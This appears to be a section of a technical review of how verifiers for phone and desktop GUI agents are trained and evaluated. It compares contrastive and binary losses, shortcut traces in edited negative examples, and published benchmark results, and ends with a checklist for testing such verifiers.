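InfoNCE compares the recorded action, with score s⁺, with all the negatives at the same step, with scores s₁, s₂ and so on:

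L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Z ], where Z = exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

This equals −s⁺/τ + log Z, and only log Z depends on the negatives. Its derivative for negative k is

dL/dsₖ = (1/τ) × exp(sₖ/τ) / Z = Pₖ/τ

Pₖ is the probability that the verifier assigns to action k when the probabilities of all the candidates must add up to 100%. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly these probabilities favour the highest-scoring candidates. BBCritic's scores are cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1, and its temperature is 0.02.

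Sun's team argue that this makes the verifier robust to wrong labels. Once the recorded action scores clearly higher than the negatives, Pₖ is small for every negative, and training almost stops lowering their scores. A valid alternative mislabelled as a negative can therefore keep a fairly high score.

That is true of the score's level but less reassuring for the ranking, because the formula also means that InfoNCE pushes hardest on the negatives that score closest to the recorded action, and these often include valid alternatives. The next table shows how the total push is divided among three negatives at step 2 of the alarm task, where the recorded action is the time field, with an invented score of 0.80.

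| Negative | Invented score | Share of the push, τ = 0.02 | Share of the push, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sat" (valid) | 0.78 | 98% | 55% |
| "Save" | 0.70 | 2% | 37% |
| Back | 0.40 | Almost 0% | 8% |

At BBCritic's temperature, nearly all of the gradient on the negatives lowers the score of the one valid action among them. As that score falls, so does the action's share of the gradient, and the shares become equal once "Sat" and "Save" have the same score. The verifier then no longer distinguishes a valid alternative from a real mistake.

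Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, describe this as a dilemma. A low temperature separates similar examples well but also pushes apart examples that belong together. Raising it reduces this problem, but the loss then treats all negatives nearly alike, including the hard ones that are most useful for training. Their illustrations with images use temperatures of 0.07 and 0.2, both well above BBCritic's, although the best value depends on how widely the scores are spread. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) therefore adapts the temperature during training.

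If different people recorded different routes, InfoNCE has the same problem as binary cross-entropy. With the earlier figures for step 2, and only those three candidates, its loss is lowest when the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.855 to the time field, 0.045 to "Sat" and 0.100 to "Save". The candidates rank in the same order as before, because changing the loss doesn't add information about routes that people rarely record.

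Mislabelling is a practical concern in BBCritic's second training stage, which uses hard negatives meant to help the model distinguish valid but inefficient actions from plausible mistakes. Labels are least reliable for these distinctions. On BBBench, BBCritic ranks the valid action first in only 51% to 53% of such pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### BBCritic's two noise experiments

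In one experiment, Sun and colleagues flipped training labels at random and measured the margin, which is the average score of correct actions minus the average score of incorrect ones. The binary verifier's margin collapsed and the agent's step success fell with it, while BBCritic stayed stable on both measures.

The formula for random errors predicts a smaller margin, since mislabelling shrinks the distance between scores. But it also predicts that the ranking stays the same, so the fall in step success needs another explanation, such as unstable training. The experiment also doesn't test the harder case, where a matching rule concentrates the wrong labels on valid alternatives instead of spreading them over all kinds of actions, as random flips do.

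The other experiment varied the number of negatives per correct action from 2 to 16, with the same data and settings for both losses:

| Loss | Step success, 2 negatives | Step success, 16 negatives | Margin, 2 negatives | Margin, 16 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 54.4% | 50.8% | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| InfoNCE | 65.6% | 66.4% | +0.78 | +0.96 |

InfoNCE was clearly better in this setup, and most of its lead was already there with two negatives. The binary verifier's margin of −0.30 is odd, though. It means incorrect actions scored higher on average than correct ones, and an excess of negatives alone shouldn't cause that, because it should lower all the scores.

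The verifier's initial probabilities may have contributed. If it starts by giving every action a probability of 0.5, each of the 16 negatives pushes scores down with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 8, while the one correct action pushes them up with a strength of 0.5. Training therefore begins with a large downward correction. If the verifier instead starts at 1/17, the true share of correct actions, the total push in each direction is 16/17 and the two cancel out. A developer can set this starting point by adding a constant of log(1/16), or about −2.8, to every raw score.

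Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues found in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) that such a constant matters. They trained models to match images with captions, using in effect binary cross-entropy on every possible pair. With a poorly chosen temperature, starting the constant at −10 instead of 0 raised accuracy on a standard image test from 53.7% to 61.0%. With a better temperature, the gain was smaller, from 61.7% to 63.0%.

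Their results also contradict the idea that binary losses can't handle many negatives or noisy data. Each image had about 16,000 wrong captions for one right one, and the team concluded that this imbalance was not a major concern. When they corrupted images and captions or shuffled the pairs at random, the binary loss still outperformed the softmax loss, which is a form of InfoNCE. This suggests that the results from Sun's team reflect their particular setup as well as their choice of loss, but it doesn't show that they chose the wrong loss, because matching captions is a different task from judging clicks.

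Zhai and colleagues also tried training on only some of the negatives. Keeping the hardest ones almost preserved the model's quality, while keeping the easiest didn't work at all. So a model trained with binary cross-entropy also learns mostly from hard negatives, which makes it vulnerable to wrong labels among them.

A better test of robustness would mislabel the same number of actions in two ways. In one version, the developer would flip labels at random. In the other, they would always mark one valid route as incorrect, such as setting the day before the time. Comparing how each loss then ranks that route against real mistakes would show, with fairly little effort, whether the loss is robust to both kinds of error.

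### Traces that give the answer away

An edited action may differ from a recorded one in ways unrelated to the mistake. People rarely click the exact middle of a button, but a program that moves a click to another element often puts it there. The verifier can then learn to treat perfectly centred clicks as wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the training examples are edited, and that all the edited clicks are exactly centred but only 1% of the recorded clicks are. A centred click then has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 99%, probability of being edited. The verifier could reach almost perfect accuracy in training from the click's position alone, without reading the instruction. In use, it would reject nearly every click by an agent that aims for the middle of buttons, and accept nearly every off-centre click.

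The circle's position can also wrongly suggest that an action is incorrect. In *GUI-Actor*'s training data, only incorrect examples have an off-centre circle, even though an agent can click the correct button near its edge.

Rules that generate other actions can make the negatives recognizable in different ways. In one example from BBBench, the candidates include typing an empty string and opening an app without specifying which one. A verifier can reject both without knowing that the task is to subscribe to a YouTube channel, so rejecting them is weak evidence that it understands the task.

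To find such traces, a developer can train a second classifier on the same labels but hide the instruction:

1. Train one version on the action alone, meaning its type, coordinates and any text.
2. Train another on the action and the screenshot, still without the instruction or the history.
3. Test both on apps that were not in the training data, and compare them with the full verifier.

On a balanced set, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a verifier that sees only the action scores 80% and the full verifier scores 85%, most of the full verifier's apparent skill could come from the form of the action. The second version's score needs a more careful reading because it can legitimately exceed 50%. Some actions, such as clicking an empty background, are wrong whatever the task is.

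Testing the same classifiers on an agent's own actions, labelled by people, helps to separate the two cases. A classifier that has learned something true about bad actions should keep some of its accuracy on these actions, while one that relies on traces of the editing should fall to about 50%.

The best fix is to use each action as both a correct and an incorrect example. A click on "Save" can be correct for one instruction and incorrect for another, at the same coordinates on the same screenshot. If every action appears equally often with each label, a classifier that can't see the instruction can't do better than chance. Rewriting the goal of a recorded step, as *GUI-Reflection* does, produces such pairs. But the rewritten goals may have a recognisable style that reveals the label, so the developer should repeat the check with the instruction visible and the action hidden.

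Taking both correct and incorrect actions from an agent's attempts, as Wang's team did, avoids traces of editing but can leave a fainter trace if several agents supply the data. If one agent is right more often and formats its actions differently, the verifier can use the format to guess which agent proposed an action, and so whether it is correct. Sampling the same proportion of correct actions from each agent would prevent this.

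## Measured results for verifiers trained on different negatives

A verifier's score depends heavily on how the test data was labelled. If the same rule labels both the training and the test data, a verifier that has learned the rule's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. Most of the published results come from four test sets, two of which have this problem.

| Test set | Contents | Source of the incorrect actions | Labelled by |
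|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 600 pairs of single actions and 450 pairs of whole runs | An agent's attempts for actions, mostly edited demonstrations for runs | Rules |
| Wang and colleagues | Actions on the test portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey | Agents' attempts | The same rule as in training |
| OS-Critic Bench, from Wu and colleagues | 438 phone, 152 desktop and 148 web actions, half of them correct | Attempts by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People |
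| BBBench, from Sun and colleagues | 18,192 candidate actions from 102 phone tasks | Other elements on the screen and a model's attempts | People |

Xiao's team report that their verifier reaches an F1 of 79.6% for single actions on their own test, compared with 72.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68.1% for GPT-4o. A verifier that accepted every action would score 66.7%, because half of the actions are correct.

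The same verifier was much less useful for choosing actions. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed ten candidates per step on AndroidControl, best-of-N selection raised its step success only from 64.9% to 65.2%. On tasks of more than ten steps, step success fell from 61.1% to 58.9%. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved more, from 60.3% to 63.1%.

The test's design may explain part of this contrast. Every correct action in it comes from a person and every incorrect one from an agent, so a verifier can do well partly by distinguishing human actions from agent actions. That doesn't help in best-of-N selection, where every candidate comes from the agent. The verifier isn't the only reason the gain is small, though, since no verifier can improve the result when all ten candidates are the same click.

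Wang's team tested three verifiers on data labelled like their training data, then used each one to guide UI-TARS 1.5 on GUI-Odyssey:

| Verifier | Accuracy on their test | Agent's step success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.9% |
| One that reasons before answering | 70.8% | 44.1% |
| First round | 83.2% | 47.8% |
| Second round | 83.6% | 50.2% |

Accuracy on this test is a poor predictor of how much a verifier improves step success. The first-round verifier is 12.4 points more accurate than the reasoning verifier, but adds only 3.7 points of step success. The second round adds another 2.4 points of step success with almost no change in accuracy. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning verifier learned from 30,000 examples, less than a tenth of the second-round data.

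Step success has the same weakness as the accuracy figure, since it too compares actions with the reference.

### Edited negatives on human-labelled actions

OS-Critic Bench avoids this problem because human experts judged each action and accepted valid steps that differed from the recording. Wu and colleagues used it to compare their edited negatives with negatives that GPT-4o identified. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50,000 positives and 50,000 negatives of one type.

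The paper reports accuracy and F1. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions, these two figures also determine how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake:

share of correct actions accepted = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

missed-error rate = share of correct actions accepted + 1 − 2 × accuracy

The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | False rejections | Missed errors |
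|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 58.3% | 66.2% | 18% | 65% |
| 50,000 negatives labelled by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3% | 8% | 81% |
| 50,000 edited negatives | 60.0% | 69.4% | 9% | 70% |
| All the edited data | 63.1% | 71.5% | 8% | 66% |
| All the edited data, plus reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 72.8% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 33% | 31% |

The verifier trained on edited negatives judged 34 more of the 738 actions correctly than the one trained on GPT-4o's negatives, and 13 more than the untrained model. But with 50,000 edited negatives, it missed slightly more errors than the untrained model did, and was more accurate only because it rejected fewer correct actions. Even when trained on the full set of about 150,000, it missed 66% of errors. This would be expected if the edited mistakes are easier to spot than an agent's own, so that the verifier learns to accept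 anything that doesn't resemble an edit.

Reinforcement learning on the same data reduced missed errors far more than the extra negatives did. Wu's team rewarded the verifier mainly for correct verdicts, with small bonuses for the right format and for reasoning that agreed with the verdict. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same recipe scored 65.3% instead of 68.0%, so differences of two or three points on this test may be noise.

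The comparison with GPT-4o's labels changes both the source of the mistakes and the reliability of the labels. It shows that edited negatives can be better than badly labelled ones, but it doesn't test them against accurately labelled mistakes from an agent.

GPT-5 is as accurate as Wu's finished verifier, but it accepts fewer incorrect actions and rejects more correct ones. Wu's verifier scores almost five points higher on F1, which doesn't separate these two kinds of error. A developer who wants to stop harmful actions might well prefer GPT-5, which misses 31% of incorrect actions, compared with 50% for Wu's verifier.

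Some edited labels are doubtful too. Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite recorded actions into mistakes. Three members of the team then looked at 50 training examples and tried to pick out the original action without being told which it was. Their majority choice matched the unfiltered labels 72.3% of the time, so they preferred the supposed mistake in more than a quarter of cases. The sample is small, and they had to choose one action even if both were acceptable, but this is a high rate of disagreement for labels that a developer might treat as certain.

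### Rollout negatives and the agents that supplied them

The main evidence for rollout negatives comes from Wang's team, who used their second-round verifier to choose among eight candidates. These are the step success rates without and with it:

| Agent | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 58.2% → 67.1% | 43.3% → 56.3% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 55.8% → 65.6% | 32.9% → 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6% → 63.8% | 40.2% → 44.8% |
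| Doubao, the closed version of UI-TARS 1.5 | 62.4% → 66.0% | 43.8% → 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% → 18.8% | 11.4% → 14.5% |

Every agent improved, but the first two, which supplied the training examples, improved by far the most. The verifier may be better at detecting their particular mistakes, or these agents may have more good candidates to choose from.

Results from Sun and colleagues help separate the two explanations, because their verifier, BBCritic, learned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attempts instead. On AndroidControl, the larger BBCritic still helped UI-TARS 1.5 more, adding 14.0 points against 9.8 for Qwen. On GUI-Odyssey the two gains were nearly equal, at 15.9 and 15.3 points, whereas GAIA's verifier had helped UI-TARS 1.5 almost four times as much as Qwen. So UI-TARS probably has more room to improve on AndroidControl, but the verifier's familiarity with UI-TARS's errors seems to explain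 much of the model's larger gain from GAIA on GUI-Odyssey.

The two teams' baselines also differ by as much as the improvements. Sun's team measured 50.5% for UI-TARS 1.5 on GUI-Odyssey without a verifier, while Wang's team reached 50.2% with one. Wang's team left out the earlier screenshots that UI-TARS normally receives, which may have made the agent weaker and easier to improve.

The most direct comparison between verifiers is how much they raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's step success on AndroidControl. Verifiers from Wang's team raised it by 2.8 and 3.2 points, while the one from Xiao's team raised it by 0.3. Wang's team credit realistic negatives for their larger gains. But Xiao's team started at 64.9% and ended at 65.2%, above the 63.8% that Wang's team reached. Xiao's team also used ten candidates instead of eight and a stricter rule for matching clicks. Their training data included both an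 agent's own attempts and edited runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rollout negatives instead of edited ones.

Xiao's results contain some evidence in favour of rollouts. Training on rule-generated examples brought the verifier's F1 on single actions to 68.2%, only slightly above the 66.7% for accepting every action. Three rounds of learning from live runs, with far fewer examples, then raised it to 79.6%. Those rounds also involved extra training and a different labelling method, so the gain can't all be attributed to the mistakes collected from live runs.

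### Removing one source at a time

Sun's team trained BBCritic first on the other elements of each screen, about 58 per step, and then on an agent's attempts. They also tried leaving out each stage:

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter version | Step success on AndroidControl |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 66.5% |
| Without the screen-element stage | 64.3% |
| Without the rollout stage | 61.3% |
| No verifier | 57.9% |

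Rollouts appear to matter more, but the comparison is uneven. The second stage makes two passes over the data and the first makes one, so leaving out the rollouts also removes two thirds of the training. The second stage also keeps some screen-element negatives, so skipping the first stage doesn't remove them completely.

The 61.3% is also hard to reconcile with the team's experiment on loss functions, where the same model reached 65.6% to 66.4% with screen-element negatives alone. The rollouts add about five points on AndroidControl if 61.3% is right, but almost nothing if the loss experiment's figures are right. The loss experiment used at most 16 negatives per step and the main training up to 64, but the paper doesn't say whether this explains the gap.

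In a better-controlled experiment, Sun's team started from one verifier that had finished the first stage and continued its training with 16 negatives per step. These were either the screen elements it had scored highest or an agent's attempts (rollouts). The loss and the recorded tasks were the same in both cases. The verifier's top-ranked action matched the reference in 60.5% of steps after training on screen elements and 66.2% after training on rollouts.

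The two kinds of negatives still differ in two ways. The verifier had already seen the screen elements in its first stage, while the rollouts were new to it. Picking the highest-scoring elements tends to select valid actions and label them incorrect, so the experiment may partly measure the harm from that selection. The test also counts only the reference action as correct. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that an agent's attempts add something that other elements on the screen don't.

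The amount of training data also matters. When Sun's team used a quarter of the AndroidControl data for both stages, the first-ranked action matched in 64.2% of steps, compared with 66.5% when they used all of it. Two verifiers trained on datasets of very different sizes could differ by a couple of points because of size alone.

### Ranking every action on the screen

BBBench tests whether a verifier puts the actions on a screen in a sensible order. Sun's team use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search results. An optimal action is worth 7 points, a suboptimal one 3, a semantic distractor 1 and an unrelated error 0. Then

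NDCG = Σ [ points at rank r / log₂(r + 1) ] / the same sum for the perfect order

In the task of buying a sweater, this gives:

| Order | NDCG |
|---|---|
| "Buy Now", "Add to Cart", cart icon, Back | 100% |
| "Buy Now", cart icon, "Add to Cart", Back | 97% |
| Back, "Buy Now", "Add to Cart", cart icon | 68% |

The measure therefore depends mostly on whether the best action is ranked first, and hardly changes when a plausible mistake is ranked above a valid alternative. Sun's team also report how often a verifier ranks the better of two actions from neighbouring levels higher, for which guessing would score 50%. GUI-Critic-R1 in the next table is the verifier that Wanyan and colleagues trained on phone actions.

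| Verifier | NDCG | Optimal before suboptimal | Suboptimal before distractor | Distractor before unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 77.8% | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 38.5% | 26.5% | 47.6% | 37.0% |
| GAIA | 63.5% | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% |
| BBCritic-7B | 83.2% | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.6% | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% |

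GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1 both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their training seems to have made them worse at ranking. Sun's team blame their binary labels.

The way they scored the models offers another explanation. They asked the untrained model to rate each action from 0 to 10. For GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1, they took the raw output for the word "Correct" and put it through the sigmoid function σ. But a model's probability for one answer depends on its outputs for the others as well. If "correct" and "wrong" were the only possible answers, with raw outputs c and w, then

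probability of "correct" = σ(c − w)

Using σ(c) alone ignores w, so the score can rise even when the model becomes surer that the action is wrong.

This appears to have happened on a screen the paper describes in detail, where the task is to subscribe to a YouTube channel. GAIA accepted both clicks on the Subscribe button and rejected the other nine actions listed, yet six of those nine scored higher than either click on Subscribe, so ranking by score contradicts GAIA's verdicts. GUI-Critic-R1's 26.5% is also far below chance, which suggests that its score is inverted rather than uninformative. Repeating the test with c − w would be easy and show how much of the loss is real.

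BBCritic's weakest result is its near-chance ordering of suboptimal actions and semantic distractors. This result can't be explained the same way, because Sun's team ranked actions by the score they had trained it to produce. Training the smaller version on all of the AndroidControl data instead of a quarter of it raised its accuracy on these pairs only from 48.2% to 51.2%. Gemini 3 Pro reached only 62.5%. A verifier that can't make this distinction will often score opening an empty cart higher than putting the sweater in it.

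On BBBench, rollouts also score higher than mined screen elements as a source of negatives, with an NDCG of 80.5% against 69.8%, but the two figures may use different versions of the measure. In the main results, the same-sized BBCritic scores 70.5% over the first eight places and 80.6% over the whole list. If the 69.8% covers only the first eight places, the real difference is less than a percentage point.

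### Results on whole tasks

AndroidWorld runs 116 tasks on an emulated phone and checks whether the agent completed them, so it doesn't need reference actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Verifier | Main source of negatives | Agent | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Edits | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31.6 | 33.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Edits | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.4 | 31.9 |
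| GAIA, tested by Sun and colleagues | Rollouts | Qwen2.5-VL | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| GUI-Critic-R1, tested by Sun and colleagues | Rollouts checked by GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| BBCritic-7B, from Sun and colleagues | Screen elements and rollouts | Qwen2.5-VL | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| Qian, on 34 of the tasks | Swapped actions and results | Qwen2.5-VL | 24.6 | 29.8 |

All the verifiers helped, but the source of their negatives doesn't predict how much. The three Sun's team tested are the easiest to compare because they guided the same agent. GUI-Critic-R1, which came last on BBBench, finished within one task of BBCritic-7B. A success rate of 30% on 116 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points, although the differences between verifiers are somewhat more reliable than that because every verifier was run on the same tasks.

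The choice of agent had a larger effect. Wu's verifier helped Qwen2.5-VL-72B complete about 11 more tasks but helped UI-TARS complete only about two more. The pattern was the same on the desktop tasks in OSWorld, where Qwen rose from 5.0% to 11.6% and UI-TARS from 29.2% to 31.0%. Wu's team suspect that UI-TARS is bad at following advice, so it often fails to correct an action even when the verifier is right to reject it.

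Qian's verifier judges actions after the device has carried them out. On AndroidWorld, its precision was 87.1% and its recall 83.4%. In a test on AndroidWorld and Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, it reached an F1 of 84.6%. A version that received a text description of the expected change instead of comparing the screenshots scored 66.2%. A verifier's input can matter at least as much as how its negatives were made. The main paper doesn't specify who labelled the actions in these tests. Qian's verifier led the best competing verifier on task success, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08).

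*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that *GUI-Shepherd*'s verifier, trained on human labels, also improves results, adding 7.7 points on AndroidWorld. In best-of-3 selection on AndroidControl, the verifier raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's step success by 3.5 points. But nobody has trained the same verifier on rule-generated labels for the same actions, so we don't know how much the human labels contributed to these gains.

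Filtering training data gave a modest gain in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 12 AndroidWorld tasks before training, 14 after training on all the collected actions and 18 after training on only the approved ones. The team made two passes over the approved actions and one over the full set to even out the amount of training, so the filter wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

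### When the agent is stronger

A verifier that helps one agent can hinder another. Several teams tested GUI-Critic-R1 without changing it, and the percentage of tasks completed went in both directions:

| Tested by | Agent | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 22.4 | 29.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld | 31.6 | 31.0 |
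| Wu and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | 29.2 | 24.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | AndroidLab | 44.2 | 49.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | AndroidLab | 58.0 | 53.6 |

The losses on OSWorld could be due to the unfamiliar platform, since this verifier was trained only on phone data. But on AndroidLab, which also uses phones, it helped the weaker agent and hurt the stronger one.

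A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a share u of the agent's proposals are correct. The verifier catches a share c of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the correct ones. After each rejection the agent tries once more. Let a be the chance that it replaces a wrong action with a correct one, and d the chance that it replaces a correct action with a wrong one. The share of correct actions then changes by

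(1 − u)ca − ufd

Wu's finished verifier has c = 50% and f = 14%, as derived above. If a is 30% and d is 50%, an agent that is right 60% of the time gains 1.8 points per step. An agent that is right 90% of the time loses 4.8 points, because the verifier has few mistakes to catch and many correct actions to reject. For strong agents, reducing false rejections may therefore matter more than adding harder negatives.

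A verifier trained on edited negatives can still help a stronger agent. Lee's team trained theirs on 16,000 edited negatives and an equal number of correct actions. Across web, phone and desktop tasks, their system raised Gemini-3-Flash's average success rate from 41.4% to 50.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.0% to 38.3%.

Much of that improvement didn't come from catching errors. The system also gives the agent a running summary of what it has achieved so far, which requires no negative examples. Lee's team tested the two parts separately on 154 web tasks:

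| Help given to the agent | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Error checking | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

When Gemini-3-Flash already had the summary, adding error checking raised the score by 2.6 points, or four tasks in a single run. Error checking helped more without the summary, but it nearly doubled Qwen3-VL-32B's time per step, from 8.2 to 15.2 seconds.

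How the edited actions were presented also affected success rates. In tests of the complete system with Qwen3-VL-32B, success on AndroidLab fell from 51.5% to 47.1% when Lee's team stopped hiding the agent's description of its action in some training examples. Success on the web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8% when they left out the red X.

### How to test a verifier

A developer can find most of these problems before using a verifier:

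1. **Hold out one rule.** Train without early stops, for example, then test on them. Repeat this for each editing rule. If the verifier catches nearly all the mistakes from rules it trained on but few from the missing rule, it will probably miss other unfamiliar errors as well.
2. **Collect another agent's actions.** Choose an agent that supplied none of the training data, preferably the one the verifier will work with. Let it act in a live app where this is safe, so that the test includes screens it reaches after a mistake.
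3. **Have people label a random sample.** Hide both the reference action and the verifier's verdict from them. They should accept any valid route and record the type and severity of each error. A second person should label part of the sample to show how often people disagree.
4. **Report missed errors by type.** With 100 errors of one type and a missed-error rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 9 points. Finding 500 errors means labelling about 2,500 actions if one in five is wrong. Rare but costly errors, such as wrong payments, need a separate search.
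5. **Report false rejections separately for valid actions that match the reference and those that don't.** If the verifier rejects 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, it has probably learned the matching rule's mistakes.
6. **Run whole tasks with and without the verifier.** Use the same agent, the same number of attempts and several runs. Include a version that picks among the candidates at random or by majority vote, since some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.
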